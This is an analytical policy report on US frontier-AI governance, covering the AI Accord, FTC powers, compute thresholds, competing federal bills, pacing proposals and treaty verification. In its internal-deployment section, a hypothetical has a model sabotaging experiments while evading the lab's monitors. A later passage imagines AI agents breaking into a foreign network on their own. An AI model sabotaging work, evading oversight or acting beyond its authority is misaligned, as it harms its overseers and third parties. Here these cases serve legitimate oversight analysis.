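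The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders is weakly worded. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies writes that any government lawyer would strike out "we believe each company should", because nobody can prove such a sentence false. The companies use "will" only about holding regular meetings. However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as saying later in the accord that they "are committed to doing this", which sounds much more like a promise.

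The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can't enforce the Accord, but it can act against companies that deceive customers. To do so, it has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choice. Under Trump, the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about those products, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*.

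If a lab told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if the lab had hired an auditor who did a superficial job, because the Accord doesn't define a proper audit. A deception case could also cover internal use if the lab had made a false claim about it. But the case would come after the fact, and a first violation usually leads to an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company breaks that order.

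Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has already opened an investigation into several AI companies. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. This advice is sensible, but it could lead labs to promise less in public, so a regulator who wants specific promises may have to require them.

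State attorneys general can also sue labs, as California has sued OpenAI, and the federal government can stop buying from them. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. That punished a lab for keeping a safeguard, which is a good reason to put any new government power under clear rules.

### What compute thresholds miss

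SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. A common estimate is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold.

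Training-compute thresholds are popular because a lab can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross them, and small companies can't afford to reach them. But frontier labs now pass the threshold of 10^26 operations quickly. If an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the computing power Epoch estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025 could perform that many in about 40 hours. A regulator can use the threshold to identify a frontier lab, but not to determine which of the lab's models is dangerous.

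A rule based on training compute ignores the computing a model uses after training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this could derail governance based on training compute. A model can do better on a hard problem, without adding to its training total, if it reasons for longer or if many copies try the problem and the developer keeps the best answer.

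Suppose a lab trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American threshold, and then lets it use 100 times the usual computing on each problem. If that improves its answers as much as ten times the training compute would have, the model performs like one trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold, but is still legally below it. The ratio between the two kinds of computing is invented for this example, and the real one varies between tasks.

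Ord treats running models heavily during training as a separate case. A lab can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to produce the improved answers quickly, and repeat. Ord suggests that this could become a form of recursive self-improvement. SB 53's compute threshold counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, while the EU's guidelines also count compute used to generate synthetic training data. A lab in California could argue that producing the answers was ordinary inference and does not count toward the threshold.

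The largest labs will exceed the thresholds anyway, so these gaps matter most for smaller labs and for developers who build on published weights. But a large lab's model can become more dangerous long after it crosses the threshold, whenever the lab gives it more chips or better tools. Regulators could require a new assessment when a model passes a capability test, or when the computing that agents use for AI research doubles.

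### What Congress could pass

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for binding federal rules, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. In June, OpenAI set out its position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Amodei set out his in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web described the bill in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

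| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model, and on what proof | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | Nobody; CAISI can only recommend changes | Federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks |
| Amodei's essay | A government agency, or private evaluators it authorises | The government, if an outside assessment supports a finding of unacceptable risk | The testing proposal doesn't address it |
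| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators, who need no licence | The government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic says it will rewrite this part |

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. Because it is only a draft, it gives nobody the power to block a model. Trahan has since co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. She argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", an alternative to the NSA's role under Trump's order.

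OpenAI's plan is strongest on information. Its periodic assessments would cover powerful internal models and progress towards recursive self-improvement, which a test before release would miss. The plan is much weaker on control, because a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the test would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up.

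If five labs each submitted a model every two months, CAISI would receive 30 a year. If each took 30 days to test, CAISI would be testing two or three at once on average. A well-funded agency could do this, but each additional version that needed its own test would add to the workload.

Khan's most important warning is that labs could face a period with no working rules. Congress could override state laws on the day a bill took effect, but CAISI might need years to develop tests for loss of control or self-improvement. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until CAISI had an equivalent one running.

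Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which need government approval before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release over risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes these dangers worse. The leaked bill would make intervention much harder to justify because it requires the danger to be imminent. A model with a 5% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon within two years would probably count as an unacceptable risk, but a court might not consider that danger imminent. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

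The June export order gives Anthropic a good argument for involving a court, since officials shut down its models without a published standard. In his essay, Amodei also asks for protection against political favouritism. But a court can provide that protection without requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. For example, an agency could order a 30-day halt based on a failed test, then have to convince a judge before extending it. Clear standards and a quick hearing would also help the law survive a free speech challenge.

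Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations and advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. A strong law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, but a committee could use Congress's existing investigative power much sooner to subpoena records about a lab's internal models. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump's interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, which means by around the start of February.

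### Whether the companies are writing their own rules

The AI Central newsletter essay *Incumbent Advantage* notes that every signatory of the Accord already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the four layers into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new staff and audits. The essay also points out that the Accord's commitments fall short of what Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly demanded that month.

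Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has also described the labs' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development. His predecessor, Lina Khan, also distrusts the companies, but she worries about the lack of binding rules rather than the new rules they want. She told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

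OpenAI replies that elected governments, not private companies, should make these decisions, and that narrow rules for the most capable models would spare start-ups. Amodei says Anthropic first supported transparency laws because nobody knew which dangers to target, then began supporting binding tests once models such as Mythos made the risks clear. He also argues that early rules can waste effort because, in Anthropic's experience, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of compliance work.

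These replies are plausible, and Congress needs technical advice from people who build the models. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it. A legislator could ask what each proposal would require its author to give up. By that test, Amodei's essay does better than OpenAI's blueprint, because its proposal would let the government stop Anthropic from selling a model. The leaked bill does worse than the essay because the government could rarely meet the bill's standard of proof. Legislators could also ask smaller labs and independent evaluators to draft the same clauses, then compare the results.

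### A model that never leaves the lab

Suppose a Californian lab with $5 billion in annual revenue finishes training a model in early 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It never releases the model. For nine months, 20,000 copies carry out AI research inside the company.

| Instrument | Does it apply? | What could the government do? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Only if the lab volunteers the model | Test it and give advice |
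| Trump's June order | Only if the lab volunteers the model | Review it, but the lab needn't plan a release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, if the lab also operates in New York | Receive summaries of internal risks and seek fines for breaches, but not order a halt |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because the model isn't on the EU market | Very little |
| Export controls | Yes, if Commerce sends another order | Require licences for foreign staff |
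| White House Accord | Yes, if the lab signed it | Nothing under the Accord itself |
| FTC's deception power | Only if the lab misled customers about the model | Investigate and order changes afterwards |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, above a capability threshold | Receive assessors' findings, but not block the model |
| Amodei's proposal | Testing applies above a compute threshold | Block "deployment", if that includes internal use |

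Suppose that in the fourth month the lab's monitors start missing the model's attempts to sabotage experiments. California officials might learn this from the next quarterly summary, if the lab noticed the problem and described it clearly. They could ask questions but couldn't make the lab stop. The Commerce Department could act within a day, but its order would remove only foreign staff, possibly including some of the people trying to fix the monitors.

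Congress could close much of this gap by defining "deployment" to include using a model for AI research inside the lab. Amodei's proposed power to block a model would then apply before release. The law would also need a deadline for the first test, such as 30 days after training ends or before the model can change the lab's training code, whichever comes first. Otherwise the lab could finish much of its research before anyone outside had examined the model.

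## Agreeing to slow down, and verifying it

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, whether one lab does so alone or several parties agree to it. Many people who build frontier models now want governments to be able to impose such limits. They disagree about when to start, how long a slowdown should last and whether it would work without China. Amodei's proposed law, which Congress hasn't passed, would bind American labs but not their foreign competitors.

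### What the July statement asks for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

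The open letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown. The signatories don't ask any lab to slow down now, and they don't say what should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The narrow request helps explain why so many people signed, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want the option.

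*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the first day, when 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, so roughly one in ten of its staff signed on the first day. The total later reached 1,386. Amodei, Pachocki, Sutskever and the chief scientist of Meta AI all signed.

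Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Their support suggests that the companies would accept such tools, and makes the statement weaker evidence of a staff revolt.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models are strong enough, and he believes an extra year or two of such research would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators in every lab, common limits for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian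 governments as far as possible.

### What Anthropic has offered to do

According to commentary from The State of Brand, Anthropic offered in June 2026 to pause if the other leading developers verifiably paused too, but it thinks the necessary verification systems could take well over a decade to build. If so, the offer won't constrain Anthropic during the years when it hopes to automate AI research. Governments can still learn from the offer what Anthropic would want from an agreement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company's rough model was the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

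According to thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, embedded evaluators were the only pacing measure Anthropic was willing to adopt alone. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company also warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of competitors with looser safety rules.

On 30 November, Amodei announced two steps that don't depend on competitors. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt from this wait.

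Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. METR's embedded staff could probably check both from internal records, but the objection will stand until they or another evaluator do so and publish the result.

### Why each lab would rather race

An example with invented numbers shows why labs make conditional offers. Two labs share a market worth 10 points. They get 5 each if both race or both slow down, but if only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each lab that races also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each lab would lose 100 points, so it reduces each lab's expected total by 2 points.

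| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and loses 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each by slowing together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

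In the table, racing gains a lab 4 points of the market and loses it 2 points through added risk to itself. If its racing added more than 4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the lab should slow down whatever its competitor did. Below that level, racing benefits the lab but still harms its competitor and also the public, whose losses the table leaves out. A director could ask managers how much they think the company's plan adds to the risk. Managers who want to continue have a reason to give a low estimate, so someone else should check it.

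If the expected penalty for cheating is more than 2 points, slowing down is each lab's best choice whatever the other does. The penalty itself has to exceed 4 points if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and 10 points if they catch a fifth.

Verification can help even without penalties. If inspectors catch A cheating early enough for B to resume racing before A has gained anything, A gets 1 instead of 7. A therefore does better by slowing down than by cheating once the chance of detection is above one in three. But this works only if each lab expects the other to slow down. If A expects B to race, A will still race.

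Anthropic's June offer fits this second case. The offer can't start a slowdown while every lab is waiting for the others, and Anthropic would gain by cheating once the others had slowed. Its competitors would therefore need to check Anthropic's compliance as carefully as it wants to check theirs.

A well-known formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, reaches a similar result with more labs. It assumes that teams differ in skill, that each chooses how cautious to be, and that caution slows a team down. The chance of disaster depends on how cautious the winning team was. More teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger.

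In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is in a close race gains more by cutting corners. Inspectors could avoid adding to that pressure by reporting only whether a lab complied, not how good its models are. The model probably overstates the reward for recklessness by assuming a single winner, since the leading labs have so far stayed within months of one another.

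### How much time each kind of slowdown would buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, has estimated the delay from several measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models Anthropic's two steps and the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of compute that labs use for capability research.

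| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research; 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| Capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

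Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than any of these would produce. Lifland generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

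The six-week delay has little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. OpenAI's pause on Astra was similarly limited because most of the chips went to other models. Anyone judging a lab's "pause" therefore needs to know what its researchers and chips are doing in the meantime.

Under Larsen and Dean's plan, labs would first disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The labs would then move chips away from capability research. In one illustration, a lab cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%.

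A percentage cap on research compute allows more research as a lab gets more chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a lab that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would be back to its original amount of research compute in about a year. A regulator who wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap as a number of chips.

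The AI Futures Project has also considered minimum shares of compute for uses such as safety research, and a ceiling on the risk a lab may create each month. A ceiling of 0.1% a month, for example, would allow about 1.2% a year. A risk ceiling would let each lab find the cheapest way to comply, but nobody can measure such a risk well enough to enforce the rule, or nearly as reliably as auditors can count chips. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the problem if the risk were higher than the "low" level the company reported.

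Labs could also agree in advance on what would trigger a pause. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a lab whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. This avoids slowing everyone down before there is a specific danger, but it gives a lab that fails a test a reason to hide the result.

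### A treaty, and how long it would need to last

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most restrictive plan. Its treaty would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely, but people could still use existing, safe AI. The treaty would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and verify how they are used. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which accepts that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

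In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Hinton and Bengio signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The two lists of signatories should not be added together as supporters of one policy, because the October signatories want a ban now while the July signatories want the means to slow down later.

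The choice between a waiting period and a treaty depends mostly on how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on the research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the US resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

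Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. A verified treaty that included China would remove only the first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered everyone. If he would not, better verification won't change his mind, and the real disagreement is about his confidence that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely.

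### What inspectors can check now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks: finding AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that test results are authentic. Inspectors would also have to visit data centres and, under a cap like Larsen and Dean's, distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

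| Task | What is possible now | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, plus satellite images of large sites | Smuggling, resale and small sites |
| Monitoring large runs | Cloud companies' records; a cooperating lab's own logs | Splitting a run between sites; more efficient algorithms |
| Inspecting data centres | Visits, if the lab and its government agree | Sites that nobody has declared |
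| Telling research from customer service | Job logs and staff interviews inside a cooperating lab | False labels; customers' conversations that become training data |

An American regulator could start with the labs that already admit outside evaluators. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure states how much of the compute used to serve customers produces outputs the lab later trains on, because otherwise some research compute could be counted as customer service. The main obstacle to this kind of audit is access rather than technology.

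Checking another country's chips is much harder. Satellites can find a gigawatt site, but they can't show what its chips are computing. The inspected government would also worry that inspectors might steal model weights or military secrets. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the US speed up work on verification technology for countries that don't trust each other. The technology would be useful even if nobody agreed to slow down, because it would give negotiators an option they lack today.

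A hidden site could be quite small. If an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about nine and a half months. They would need roughly 15 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary commercial data centre. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years about 1,100 chips and 1.6 megawatts would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time.

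A hidden site with ten thousand H100s would have less than 1% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so it couldn't keep up with labs that were only slowing down. It would matter much more under a complete halt, because the labs that complied would stop advancing while the hidden site caught up and passed them.

A limit on computing power alone would become less effective every year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that progress would continue through better data and algorithms, so it also considers how to verify a ban on some research. The ban might cover research on methods for spreading one training run across many distant sites, which would make chips much harder to monitor.

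Inspectors can look for the chips that researchers need to test their ideas, and for the few people who can advance the frontier. Automated research would make tracking the researchers less useful, because a government that wanted to hide a project would no longer have to recruit well-known scientists whose disappearance from public work others might notice. This is a good reason to build the verification system before the labs reach their goal of an automated researcher.

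### What the US and China have put in writing

In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei's November essay links to a White House fact sheet on the incident hotline. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American lab's AI agents broke into a Chinese network on their own, the US government could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack.

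Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement.

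Nothing announced so far limits training, chips or research. In September, the US and Chinese governments had both rejected calls for a slowdown. Trump said a slowdown would let China catch up, and Beijing described the labs' warnings as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A written promise to tell each other about large training runs would be better evidence of a change in position than another statement about human control, because each side could check some of the other's reports against satellite images.

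### Objections to slowing down

**Lost benefits.** Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths. Moving chips from research to customers would spread the benefits of existing models faster, and Fist and colleagues make this one of their conditions for any intervention. But it wouldn't help a patient whose treatment depends on a model that nobody has built yet. Supporters of a slowdown have to argue that the lower risk is worth that loss.

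**China's advantage.** Anthropic put the American lead at several months at least, so a long slowdown by the US alone could hand the lead to China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese labs would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is a good answer for a delay of a few months, especially if the US keeps its export controls, but a much weaker one for a delay of several years, since China has skilled researchers and makes its own chips.

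**Concentrated power.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A government agency that approved each training run could also favour its friends. A fixed percentage cap gives officials less discretion, but it favours labs with more chips. On Epoch's estimates for December 2025, a 15% cap would leave OpenAI about 260,000 H100-equivalents for capability research and SpaceX about 93,000. Capping every lab at the same number of chips would remove that advantage, though the largest labs would resist it.

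Labs would keep receiving chips during a slowdown and could use the whole stockpile for research when it ended. A lab that went from a 15% cap on research's share of its compute back to 64% would more than quadruple its research compute overnight. A regulator could prevent this jump by raising the cap a few points at a time and requiring new safety tests at each step. The labs would still have the extra chips, so the agreement should set this schedule before the slowdown begins.

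US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so a pact to train fewer or weaker models might break it. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every frontier lab, because the labs would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal. Until it does, each lab can independently adopt a published rule, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, with much less legal risk than a private agreement to limit training.
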